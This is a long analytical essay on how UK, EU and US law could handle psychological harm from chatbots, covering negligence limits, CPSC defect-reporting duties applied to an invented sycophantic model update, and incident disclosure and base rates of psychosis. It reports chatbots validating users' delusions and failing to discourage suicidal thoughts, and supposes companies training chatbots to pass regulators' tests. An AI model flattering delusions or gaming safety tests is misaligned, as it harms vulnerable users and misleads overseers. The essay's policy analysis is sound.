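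Relatives are in a weaker position. If the man's mother becomes ill after finding his body, lawyers would call her a secondary victim, because her illness comes from what happened to someone else. To claim in negligence, she would need to have had a close tie of affection with him and to have witnessed an accident or its immediate aftermath. In Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024), two daughters saw their father die of heart disease that doctors had allegedly failed to diagnose. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because there had been no accident. A suicide after four months of conversation with a chatbot may not count as an accident either.

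In *Time to cut ties*, Goold and Kelly (2024) want to reform these limits and quote the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's view that the field contains "the silliest rules". It is unclear how far the limits apply to claims under the 1987 Act, which judges have rarely had to interpret.

The Law Commission seems to have come to psychological harm late. When it set out the scope of its review in December 2025, it asked whether AI required a wider definition of damage and gave loss of data as an example. Freshfields noticed that psychological harm was missing. By October 2026 the Commission was provisionally proposing "a new framework for the compensation of psychiatric harm".

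Any such framework must specify whether a claimant needs a diagnosis and which relatives can claim. Requiring a diagnosis would bring British law close to the EU directive and would leave dependence on a chatbot uncovered. The precedent for relatives is discouraging, because the Law Commission recommended relaxing the rules for them in 1998 and Parliament never enacted the change.

Northern Ireland will change its law before the rest of the UK. CMS points out that it is due to adopt the new EU directive by 9 December 2026. People there would then have express protection for their psychological health against defective chatbots, while people in England would have to wait for the Law Commission, the government and Parliament to act.

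### Dependence, divorce and lost savings

In *The Teddy Bear That Bites*, the barrister Harry Lambert describes people who withdraw from their families in favour of a chatbot that never gets angry. He calls such cases "sub-clinical" and concludes that they create no legal liability, unless perhaps a court treats the addiction itself as a personal injury. He also thinks they far outnumber the deaths. If he is right, the law does not cover the most common harm, though there are good reasons why a regulator would struggle to deal with it.

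One obstacle to counting psychological harm as injury is that nobody has agreed how to measure it. One research team counted people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and another asked directly about emotional dependence. A person could qualify on one measure and not the other. Even gaming disorder, which has an official definition, drew objections from researchers who feared that doctors would treat an enthusiastic hobby as a disease.

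Dependence also develops slowly. The company may have updated the model several times during the man's four months with the chatbot, and by the time his wife leaves, nobody may be able to run the version that first agreed with him. The EU directive allows up to 25 years, instead of the usual 10, for personal injuries that take a long time to appear, and the Law Commission has proposed the same period for latent harm. These longer limits would help only partly, because a claimant's evidence may already have disappeared with an old model.

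People also disagree about which outcomes are bad. If a chatbot tells a woman that her violent husband won't change and she leaves him, most people would be glad. An authority that counted divorces as injuries would have to decide which marriages should have survived. It would have the same difficulty with lost savings, because someone who spends them on a hopeless business may have been misled or may have taken a risk that the authority wouldn't take.

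Finally, a design may affect each person only slightly and still matter because many people use it. Suppose psychologists agree on a dependence score, and 2 per cent of a chatbot's users score above the level they consider worrying. A warmer design then raises everyone's score by a fifth of a standard deviation, about as large as the effect in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of users above that level rises to 3.2 per cent, which is about 1.2 million more people among 100 million users. But for any one person above that level, there is only a 37 per cent chance that the design made the difference, which is too low to prove a claim.

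### Fraud, floods and personal choice

Judges have defended the line mostly on practical grounds. In Consolidated Rail v. Gottshall (1994), the US Supreme Court worried about fraudulent claims that juries could not detect, a flood of trivial lawsuits, and liability with no predictable limit. In a 1998 case brought by police officers who had worked at the Hillsborough football disaster, the British judge Lord Steyn added that the prospect of compensation can delay a claimant's recovery.

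Courts should worry less about fraud when a chatbot is involved, because the user usually has a dated transcript of the conversations. A bystander who says an accident traumatised him may have no such record. Somebody could stage a delusional conversation to win compensation, but staging four months of nightly messages would be hard work. The transcript doesn't prove that the user became ill, however, and psychiatrists still rely heavily on what patients tell them.

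The worry that courts would face too many claims is more serious. A company can't easily tell which of its unwell users would have been ill anyway, and it might settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them. But refusing real victims merely because there are many of them would be unjust, and a diagnosis at least gives the court a way to choose between claims.

Worries about feigned illness and a flood of claims are not good reasons for a safety regulator to draw the same line as the courts. A regulator that orders a correction doesn't award money to each user, so users gain little by feigning illness, and one order can deal with a million cases. The regulator may receive a flood of complaints, but it can investigate a sample. Courts developed their restrictions to limit compensation, and Feldman's position in effect applies a similar restriction to a system that pays none.

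The strongest objection, for regulators as well as courts, is personal choice. Adults are free to waste their evenings, hold strange beliefs and prefer a chatbot's company to their relatives'. Lambert asks why the maker of an addictive chatbot should be liable if the maker of a delicious chocolate bar is not. He answers that eating too much chocolate remains a choice, while chatbot companies create the addiction and build it into their business.

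That distinction is weaker than it looks, because a confectioner can also design for craving, as Lambert concedes in his own example. He also relies on Zak Stein's hypothesis that long chatbot use disrupts the brain's mirror neurons, which supposedly help people read each other, and can cause psychosis even in people with no previous vulnerability. The trials have not shown anything like this, although they involved much lighter use than the cases he has in mind.

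A better answer depends on what the user knows. Someone who buys a companion chatbot because he wants a devoted artificial friend has chosen the attachment, and a regulator should be slow to take it from him. The man with suspicions about his wife wanted to know the answer to his question, and he had no way of knowing that the chatbot would have agreed with almost anything. He didn't choose that, so respect for his autonomy is a reason to correct the chatbot.

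Lambert thinks delusions will be harder to litigate than suicides because the chatbot acts as an agreeable companion and doesn't actively encourage harm. The chat logs from people who reported psychological harm make that less certain. The chatbots often told users that they or their ideas had great significance, which sounds much like encouragement.

### Acting before anyone is ill

A regulator can act on the risk of harm before anyone has a diagnosis. In Metro-North v. Buckley (1997), the US Supreme Court refused damages for fear of cancer to a railway worker who had spent years covered in asbestos dust but had no symptoms. A regulator could have restricted the same dust without waiting for him to fall ill.

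The risk must still be of a harm the law recognises. Dependence on chatbots isn't itself an injury, but it might matter. If researchers showed that it leads to depression, a regulator could treat a design that fosters dependence as a hazard, much as it treats a frayed cable as a hazard before the cable shocks anyone.

Lead is the best precedent for acting on slow, small and widespread harm. American law limits lead in most children's products to 100 parts per million. At low doses, lead rarely makes a child visibly ill, but it may lower the child's IQ by a few points, and no parent could prove that one toy was responsible. Safety law therefore already protects minds as well as bodies, at least from chemicals. Attachment to a chatbot differs from lead exposure because doctors can't measure it with a blood test and many people want it.

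American courts also expect solid evidence. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde, relying heavily on a rat study to estimate the cancer risk. A federal appeals court overturned the ban the following year, partly because the study was too small to support such a precise estimate. Banning a chatbot feature on the basis of a few weeks of questionnaires would invite the same challenge.

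The EU regulation makes early action easier. Its definition of a serious risk includes risks whose effects are not immediate, and it requires authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, which permits action while the science remains uncertain. But the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for rating risks suit chatbots badly. Under the guidelines, an authority chooses one of four levels of severity, then estimates the probability that a user will suffer the harm while the product is in use.

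In the earlier invented example, an update to a chatbot with 100 million users causes 30 extra hospital admissions a week. If every admission involves a different person, that is 1,560 a year, or about 1.6 per 100,000 users. If the authority puts psychosis at the third level, which covers injuries that normally need hospital care and affect someone for more than six months, the guidelines would rate the risk as medium. It would become high at 1 in 10,000 and serious at 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 admissions a year. The scale measures the danger to one user, so it gives little weight to a small danger even when an enormous number of people face it.

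British online-safety law more directly addresses the number of people at risk. The Online Safety Act 2023 counts psychological harm as harm, and its duties to children can extend to content that presents a material risk of significant harm to "an appreciable number" of them. Pinsent Masons' *Body stigma and depression content earmarked for stricter UK regulation* reports that the UK's online-safety regulator proposed tighter control of children's access to content about those subjects. The regulator did not have to identify a child whom a specific post had made ill.

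### Testing replies instead of proving injury

Product-safety officials often use a simple measurement instead of proof that anyone was hurt. American inspectors put small toy parts into a cylinder an inch and a quarter wide. If a part from a toy for children under three fits entirely inside, the toy is illegal, even if no child has ever choked on it. A regulator could likewise send a chatbot a standard set of delusional messages and limit how often it may endorse them.

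The cylinder works because everybody understands how a small part blocks a child's throat. Researchers understand much less about how a chatbot's reply makes someone ill, and a plausible measurement can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. In a later large trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

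Warmth could also be a poor guide, since warmer chatbots made people in the British trial more attached without measurably changing their mental health on average. A regulator that limited attachment to protect mental health might deprive many users of something they value and prevent very little illness. Whether a chatbot endorses delusions is a better measure, because endorsing a delusion is much closer to the feared injury and has little value to the user.

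Regulators have previously acted on signs of suicide risk rather than deaths. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4 per cent of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide, but the agency required its strongest warning. Doctors then prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people, and researchers still disagree about whether suicide attempts rose as a result.

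Without comparable trials of chatbots, a regulator that limited delusion reinforcement would need to keep counting hospital admissions to learn whether the limit worked.

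## What would a duty to report defects require of a chatbot company?

A regulator can correct a fault only after learning about it, and the company usually learns first. Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act therefore requires companies to immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about dangerous products. The Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that runs in a browser, but it is a detailed model for a law that would cover one.

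Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot to 100 million weekly users in February 2027. On Monday 1 March, its safety team finishes a test in which simulated users make delusional statements. The new version affirms them in 60 of 1,000 conversations, compared with 20 of 1,000 for the previous version. Nobody has complained. Assume that the Act covers the chatbot and that psychosis counts as an injury.

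### Does the test result trigger the duty?

U.S. law requires a company to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in four situations. Two involve breaches of safety rules, and the Commission has no rules about how chatbots behave. The other two arise when a company has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company must report even if it has no proof and no one has been injured.

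CPSC's *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019) explains that the agency reads those words as requiring companies to evaluate test reports and quality-control data as well as complaints and lawsuits, so the safety team's result counts as information. But the size of the test matters. If the team had run only 100 conversations with each version, 6 failures against 2 could easily have been chance. With 1,000 each, chance would produce the same difference in failure rates, or a larger one, less than once in 100,000 attempts.

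The duty covers only products that a company has already distributed. If the team had finished its test in January, the company could have fixed the model without telling anyone. If the company had released the model without fixing it, the duty would have begun with the release.

The Commission uses "defect" broadly, for any flaw that makes a product work badly or fail, including a design flaw. In the agency's examples, a knife's sharpness is not a defect, because it makes the knife useful as well as dangerous, but a kite made of material that conducts electricity is defective, even though the material makes it beautiful. A chatbot's agreeable manner is more like the kite's material than the knife's sharpness, though a chatbot company might argue the opposite. A chatbot can be pleasant company without agreeing with a user's delusion that the neighbours are sending coded messages.

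A defect creates a substantial hazard if it poses a substantial risk of injury because of its pattern, the number of defective products, the severity of the risk or some other reason. Any one of these can be enough. Here the fault affects all 100 million users of the new version.

Severity is harder to judge. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that is 70,000 people. If each had one conversation like those in the test, the chatbot would affirm the delusions of 4,200 of them, up from 1,400. But the testers wrote their messages to provoke bad replies, and nobody knows how many of the additional 2,800 people would become more ill. The company could argue in good faith that it had evidence of bad replies but not of a risk of injury.

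The Commission tells companies to report if in doubt, and the word "could" in the Act also supports reporting. The company should probably report, though a manager could reasonably argue against it.

### When the clock starts

The Commission's rules treat a company as having information once it reaches an employee who can appreciate its significance, as a member of the safety team surely can. The Commission then allows up to five days for the information to reach the person responsible for reporting, ten days for an investigation and 24 hours to report, not counting weekends and holidays. If each step takes the maximum time, the result reaches the responsible executive by Monday 8 March, the investigation ends by Monday 22 March and the report is due on Tuesday 23 March.

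The company may have less time than that. If it repeats the test on 10 March and the result shows that it must report, the 24 hours start then. It could ask for more time by showing that a longer investigation is reasonable, but it couldn't spend a year studying whether affirming users' delusions leads to hospital admissions. The Commission tells companies not to wait for complete or accurate estimates of risk.

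Companies often use one model to grade another's conversations, so a result may be stored before any employee reads it. That would be a weak excuse for not reporting a defect, because the Commission also treats a company as knowing whatever it would have discovered with due care. A law written for chatbots could rule out this excuse by starting the reporting period when the system records the result.

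Some of these rules may not survive a challenge in court. Baiocco and Stone (2024), in *Product Brief*, point out that the 24-hour limit and the list of information to evaluate come from the Commission, not from Congress, so courts need not defer to them. A chatbot company might gain little by making this argument, because the court would still have to apply Congress's requirement to report "immediately". The company could also lose the ten days allowed for investigation, since they too come from the Commission. Legislators could avoid the dispute by putting the time limits in the statute.

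### What the regulator would receive

A short first report identifies the product and its maker, and describes the possible defect and the injury it might cause. A full report follows, and most of its contents have a reasonable equivalent for chatbots.

| What the Commission asks for | What a chatbot company might send |
|---|---|
| Model and serial numbers, with a picture or sample | Version identifiers and access to both versions |
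| Technical drawings and test results | Changes to training and instructions, test conversations and grading rules |
| Complaints and reports of injury | User complaints and related conversations, with names removed |
| A dated account of events leading to the report | Who saw the 6 per cent result, when, and what they did |
| The number of units in shops and homes | The number of users, and the businesses that build on the model |
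| Planned repairs and notices to customers | Planned changes to the model and messages to users |

The dated account may reveal the most, because it would show whether anyone suspected the problem before the release. The chief executive normally signs the report, but signing it doesn't admit a defect, and the company may deny one in the report.

The Commission's staff would then make a preliminary decision about whether the hazard was substantial. They could close the case, ask for more information or negotiate a correction. The Commission can also subpoena documents and demand answers under oath. If the company refused to act, the Commission would have to offer it a hearing before ordering a correction, but could ask a court to stop distribution in the meantime. The Commission would also need staff who could rerun the test, which takes different skills from checking whether a heater catches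 fire.

Users might never hear about a reported defect. Congress generally bars the Commission from publishing a defect report unless it files a formal complaint, accepts a settlement that deals with the product, gets the company's consent or finds that public health and safety require publication. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but it would have an unusual drawback for chatbots. Companies train them in similar ways, so a rival's product may have the same fault, and the rival might not find out. The law could let a regulator share the test that revealed the fault with other developers without naming the company whose chatbot failed it.

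### What happens to companies that report late

CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the current civil penalty limits at $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. The Act provides for adjusting both limits for inflation from January 2027. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime, and executives who authorise one can face up to five years in prison.

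The closest parallel to a chatbot company quietly adjusting its model is Shimano's handling of its bicycle cranksets. According to CPSC's *Shimano Agrees to Pay $11.5 Million Civil Penalty for Failure to Immediately* (2026), Shimano received thousands of warranty claims about the cranksets between 2013 and 2022, along with dozens of injury reports. During that time it made nine rounds of design and manufacturing changes to stop the parts breaking, but didn't report the problem immediately. The law firm Venable (2026) writes that "product improvement is not a substitute for regulatory reporting." So if the chatbot company went back to the old version on 3 March, it would still have to report what it had found.

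Other delays have also lasted years. CPSC's *Daikin Agrees to Pay $8.5 Million Civil Penalty for Failure to Immediately* (2026) describes over a dozen reports of fires involving Daikin's air conditioners and heat pumps between 2017 and 2023. Royal Sovereign, which imported portable air conditioners, paid a civil penalty of $16.025 million and then pleaded guilty to a crime. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences for Defective Product* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $24 million and says the business closed.

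These cases show that the Commission can punish companies for not reporting defects, but also that companies often don't report promptly despite the duty. They can't show how many companies never report. The Commission reached only two penalty settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle CPSC* (2026).

Fines also don't always change a company's habits. Johnson Health Tech, which sells treadmills, had already paid two penalties for similar failures when it agreed to pay $16.875 million in August 2026. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, said that the company must also create a permanent product-safety post and submit sworn compliance reports for three years. Such requirements may be a better remedy than a fine for a large chatbot company,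 because a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $17.15 million about every 15 hours.

The U.S. Senate's *CAP Act of 2026* (2026) would apparently remove the limit on the total penalty for a series of violations. Each product involved is a separate violation under the Act, so a chatbot company's maximum penalty would depend on what counts as a product. At the current rate, the maximum for a company with 100 million users would be $120,000 if the chatbot is one product and $12 trillion if each user has their own. A limit based on the company's revenue would make more sense.

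State attorneys general can enforce parts of the Act, but not the duty to report. Even if the Act covered chatbots, the 42 attorneys general who wrote to the companies would have to rely on the Commission to enforce that duty, and the Commission had only one commissioner left by March 2026.

### Three lawsuits over one model

Congress added section 37 in 1990 out of concern that companies were reporting too few hazards, according to LexBlog. A manufacturer must report if three lawsuits over the same model, each alleging death or grievous bodily injury, end in a settlement or a judgment for the claimant within a fixed two-year period. It has 30 days to report after the third settlement or judgment.

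The company doesn't have to decide whether its product is defective or caused the harm, which is an advantage in chatbot cases, where causation is usually the main dispute. If the Act covered chatbots, the manufacturer would have to report the Character.AI settlements of January 2026 if three of them concerned the same model and became final by the end of that year.

The periods are fixed, and the current one ends on 31 December 2026, so two settlements that month and a third in January would not trigger a report. A report can also come long after the harm. Sewell Setzer died almost two years before his family's case settled.

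Non-fatal injuries qualify less easily. CPSC's *Reports Submitted Pursuant to Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act* includes injuries that need at least 30 consecutive days of in-patient care in an acute hospital. A long admission for psychosis might qualify if a court accepted that the injury was "bodily", but dependence on a chatbot would not.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as the same model. CPSC's *16 CFR § 1116.8* (2010) bases the decision on substantial and material differences between products, and doesn't treat the manufacturer's own model number as decisive. A company therefore couldn't avoid reporting by renaming its chatbot. But if it retrained the chatbot to be much warmer, it would have a good argument that the result was a new model. Three deaths involving three successive versions might then never lead to a report.

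The rules deal sensibly with components. A component's maker may have to report if people sue it over three different finished products, even if no single product has reached three cases. On that approach, a developer whose model had led to one settled lawsuit in each of three apps couldn't avoid reporting on the grounds that the apps were different.

### The European duty to notify

If the EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers chatbots, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its chatbot is dangerous would have to immediately correct it, warn consumers and notify national authorities through an online portal. A product is dangerous if it poses more than the minimum risk compatible with its use, and the hazard need not also be "substantial". A rise from 2 to 6 per cent is good evidence that the extra risk was avoidable.

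When manufacturers learn of an accident that has caused death or serious harm to health, including illness, they must separately notify authorities without undue delay. In the invented case, no accident has come to light, so only the duty concerning dangerous products would apply.

American law allows ten days for investigation, but the EU regulation sets no such period, so a company is less certain about its deadline. The most useful difference for chatbots is that EU manufacturers must analyse a product's risks before selling it and investigate complaints afterwards, whereas American law has no comparable general duty to look for unknown defects. Great Britain's General Product Safety Regulations 2005 also require producers to notify authorities about unsafe products.

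### What legislators would have to rewrite

A law for chatbots needs a clearer threshold than "a defect which could create a substantial product hazard". The regulator could publish a standard set of delusional conversations and require a report whenever a chatbot affirms the delusion in more than, say, 3 per cent of them. The regulator would have to supply the conversations, because a company could lower its rate by writing easier ones. The regulator might also require a report when a chatbot gets much worse, even if it stays below the limit.

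Reporting every apparent deterioration would swamp the regulator. Suppose a company checks each weekly update for 40 kinds of bad behaviour and reports any increase so large that chance would produce it only one time in 20. Even if the chatbot never got worse, the company would file about two false reports a week. Requiring a fresh test to confirm each result would reduce that to about five a year. The law would also need to set a minimum size for reportable increases, because a test with millions of conversations can detect changes too small to matter.

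Faults that a company knows about and tolerates need separate treatment. In the invented case, the company had already released a version that affirmed delusions 2 per cent of the time. If 6 per cent is a defect, 2 per cent may be one too, but no company can promise zero. The Act excuses a company from reporting a defect if it knows the Commission has already been told about it, so a company that had reported the 2 per cent rate could argue that the 6 per cent rate was the same defect. Companies could instead file their known failure rates at each release and report again if a rate rose by more than a set amount. The regulator would have to make clear that accepting the figures didn't mean approving them.

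The law must also define what counts as a version. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour through its instructions or memory without retraining the model, and may give different users different variants on the same day. It would be simpler to apply the duty to the chatbot as a continuing service and require the company to keep a dated copy of every materially different variant. Lawsuits over successive versions could then count together under a rule like section 37.

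Finally, the law must cover businesses that build on another company's model. The Act already applies to retailers and distributors as well as manufacturers. BJ's Wholesale Club paid $9 million for failing to report the Royal Sovereign air conditioners it had sold (Crowell & Moring, *When Silence Speaks*). A retailer or distributor can meet its duty by writing to the manufacturer about the problem and sending the Commission a copy.

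That procedure would suit the maker of a toy panda that runs on someone else's model, because the toy maker hears from parents but can't inspect the model's training. The model's developer may have the test showing 6 per cent but not know that small children now talk to the model. The law should therefore require developers to pass their defect reports to business customers. If the toy maker's own instructions cause the fault, the toy maker should file the full report.

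### Would companies stop looking for problems?

The company in the invented case has to report because it ran a test. A rival that never tests for delusion reinforcement may have nothing to report, even if its chatbot is worse. The Act partly addresses this by penalising companies for what they should have known. But Congress mentioned the care needed "to ascertain the truth of representations". That wording fits a company that ignored a complaint better than one that never thought of running a test.

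The penalty cases are a poor guide to chatbots. When a crankset breaks or an air conditioner catches fire, customers complain, even if the manufacturer isn't looking for defects. A man whose chatbot has just confirmed his belief that he is a prophet is more likely to give the response a thumbs-up than to complain. Much of the evidence of chatbot defects exists only if the company looks for it, so a duty to report could reward companies for not looking more than it does with physical goods. Companies would still have commercial reasons to test, but they might test less often or describe the results more vaguely.

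Strict enforcement could make this worse. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) reports that the Commission now plans to review every recall for late reporting, including those under its Fast Track programme, which used to get a lighter investigation. The reviews should catch more companies that hid a defect, but a company that has hesitated for a month may decide that staying silent is safer than reporting. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$15.8 Million Penalty for Product Safety Violation Highlights Disagreements Within CPSC* reports that, after an earlier settlement, one commissioner worried about a near-maximum penalty for a first-time offender that might simply have misjudged the hazard. Chatbot companies would often be in that position, because the science of psychological harm is so unsettled.

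Mandatory testing is the most direct remedy, since companies could no longer avoid reporting defects by not looking for them. American law already requires companies to have outside laboratories test children's products against the applicable safety rules. A regulator could require chatbot companies to run standard tests before each major release and every month afterwards, and to submit all the results. Companies might train their chatbots to pass the tests, so the regulator should keep some of the test conversations secret and replace them regularly.

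A safe harbour could protect companies from penalties for honest mistakes. It might cover any company that ran the required tests, kept the results and reported within the deadline, even if its first report underestimated the danger. It shouldn't protect the company from an order to correct the chatbot or from claims by injured users. Otherwise a company could file a prompt one-page notice, leave the fault in place and still be immune.

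Whistleblower protection helps staff expose defects that a company conceals. The Act forbids companies to dismiss employees for telling their employer, the federal government or a state attorney general about what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Any new law would need to give staff at chatbot companies the same protection. It should cover reports of test results as well as clear violations, because an engineer may not know whether 6 per cent is high enough to break the law. This protection would help if a manager ordered the safety team to delete its result on 2 March, but not if the manager had cancelled the test in February, because there would be no result to report.

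## What could mandatory incident disclosure show?

Incident disclosure can begin when somebody has come to harm and nobody yet knows why, whereas a duty to report defects depends on somebody finding the fault. If the man who asked a chatbot every night for four months whether his wife was secretly recording him were now in hospital with psychosis, his admission might be the first sign of a fault that the company's tests missed, or it might be a coincidence.

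Regulators, the public and the man himself need different things from a report of his case. A regulator needs it quickly and in detail, including the model version and the relevant conversations. Researchers, journalists and other users need the total number of cases, the number of users and the versions involved, so they can compare products. The man, or his family, needs to know whether the chatbot had a fault that affected him and what to do about it. One document can't meet all these needs, because publishing the details that help a regulator would humiliate the man.

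### Medicines, vaccines and aircraft

Regulators of other products have collected incident reports for decades. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues trace the American systems back to Elixir Sulfanilamide in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. This medicine killed more than 100 people after its maker sold it without safety testing. In 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions. Manufacturers must now report these to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. The rules for medical devices are similar. In Britain, doctors and patients can report a reaction to the medicines regulator through the Yellow Card scheme, even if they only suspect that a medicine caused it.

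NASA runs a reporting system for aviation near misses on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who reports a mistake gets protection from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate, and NASA publishes the reports without names. A near miss with a chatbot might be a conversation in which it endorsed a delusion and a relative stepped in before anyone was harmed.

Most of these systems miss a large share of incidents, but officials can still use the reports to decide what to investigate. In 1999 American officials had 15 reports of infants whose bowels had become blocked after a new rotavirus vaccine, most of them within a week of a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. At the ordinary rate, about 15 infants would have developed the condition in the week after a dose, so the reports alone showed no excess. But officials knew that doctors report only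 some of the cases they see, so they suspended the vaccine and compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. They found roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

Regulators also look for signals by comparing the share of complaints that concern a particular harm across products. For example, a regulator might hold 400 complaints about one chatbot, 80 of them about delusions, and 3,000 about all other chatbots, 150 of them about delusions. Delusions would then account for 20 per cent of complaints about the first chatbot and 5 per cent about the rest, a ratio of 4. Drug regulators often treat a ratio of 2 or more as a reason to investigate, if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works even when most people never complain and nobody knows how many users each product has. It fails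 if a newspaper story about one chatbot prompts its users to come forward. It also fails if every chatbot causes delusions equally often, since the ratio would then be 1. This second problem is serious for chatbots because companies train them in similar ways.

The closest thing to mandatory incident disclosure for chatbots is a web form through which people send accounts to the Human Line Project, a support group. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. People also reported job losses, broken relationships and four deaths by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and pairs of raters agreed only moderately about which ones described delusions.

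In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations that month. They add that growing use might explain the pattern. The timing of the form might explain it too, because it opened in August 2025, when people who had fallen ill that spring or summer were most likely to be searching for help. The cluster is a good reason to investigate the April changes, but it is weak evidence that they caused the harm.

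### The cases that would happen anyway

Vaccine officials could work out how many infants would have fallen ill by chance. The same calculation for chatbots produces an alarmingly large number.

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues pooled studies from many countries in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (2019) and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users in late 2025 would include about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would talk to the chatbot about their new beliefs as they fell ill, and their families would find the transcripts.

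The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 22.0 to 31.7, or 176,000 to 254,000 cases among 800 million users. A chatbot that caused 20,000 additional cases a year would leave the total well within that range. The interval understates the uncertainty, because rates differed as much as tenfold between places, most of the studies were European, and they covered only people aged 18 to 64. The rate among men is about 1.4 times that among women, and young people are at higher risk, so a chatbot popular with young men would have more cases than average among its users even if it caused none.

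A raw count of psychosis among users, whether large or small, therefore can't show whether a chatbot is dangerous. The 185 accounts came in over six months, and in that time over 100,000 ChatGPT users would have developed psychosis by chance alone. People misread raw counts from the American vaccine database during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they presented every death reported after vaccination as a death caused by it.

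### Comparisons that could reveal an excess

In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, an update caused 30 additional hospital admissions a week. Suppose all 30 are first episodes of psychosis. At the pooled rate, about 510 users a week would have had a first episode anyway, so the total rises to about 540. Weekly totals typically vary by about 20 through chance, so one week's total would be weak evidence of an increase. After ten weeks, a regulator that saw every case would have counted about 5,400 cases instead of 5,100, and chance would almost never produce a gap that big.

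This works only if the regulator knows how many cases the chatbot's own users had before the update, because a published average would be off by far more than 6 per cent. The regulator also needs to receive nearly all the cases. If it received one in ten, it would have about 540 reports after ten weeks instead of the 510 expected without the update, and that difference could easily be chance.

Releasing the update to randomly chosen users first would avoid the problem, because the background rate would be the same in both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise in first episodes within a month, a company would need about 20 million people in each group. A large chatbot company has enough users, but to learn their diagnoses it would need to link accounts to health records, which few users would welcome.

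Researchers can also compare each person's risk at different times, as they often do in vaccine studies. If episodes of psychosis cluster in the weeks after people start using a chatbot heavily, differences between users can't explain it. But someone who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness could be causing the use. It is better to count from the date of an update, because users don't choose it. Better still, investigators could check whether cases fall again after the company withdraws the update, as doctors check whether a rash clears when a patient stops taking a drug. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only days, so it left little to measure.

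Health records can reveal cases without anyone having to volunteer a report. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Clinicians recorded 24 of these cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. But ChatGPT had about six times as many weekly users at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2024, and doctors had started to hear and ask about the problem. Either change could account for the difference.

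Sixty-one per cent of the cases involved a first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the study's patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless use of AI. Bergson and colleagues recommend routinely asking psychiatric patients about AI use, which would help to show whether the difference arose because doctors asked new patients about it more often.

### What public databases record

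Without a reporting system, researchers have mostly relied on the news. The AI Incident Database, built from articles that volunteers submit, held 1,460 incidents in 2026. An automated news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held more than 9,000. Both can preserve useful details, including what companies promised after an incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses their records to classify companies' responses. It lists the protections for teenagers that OpenAI planned after Adam Raine's death as "Announced only".

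Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested whether such databases could reveal a trend. They tried to count the conversations each year in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024, which described two people, and 12 for 2025. An automated count put the number of harmful events in the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that weren't about individual incidents, one of which was OpenAI's published estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's records, they were left with one person for 2024 and four for 2025.

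They therefore made an estimate from other sources. They multiplied the number of American chatbot users by OpenAI's rate of suicidal conversations, and then by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

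By this estimate, the rate of bad replies per conversation fell to about 55 per cent of its 2024 level, but the total number of bad replies rose by two-thirds because many more people were using chatbots. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty, they gave it a probability of 59 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance that the danger per conversation was rising.

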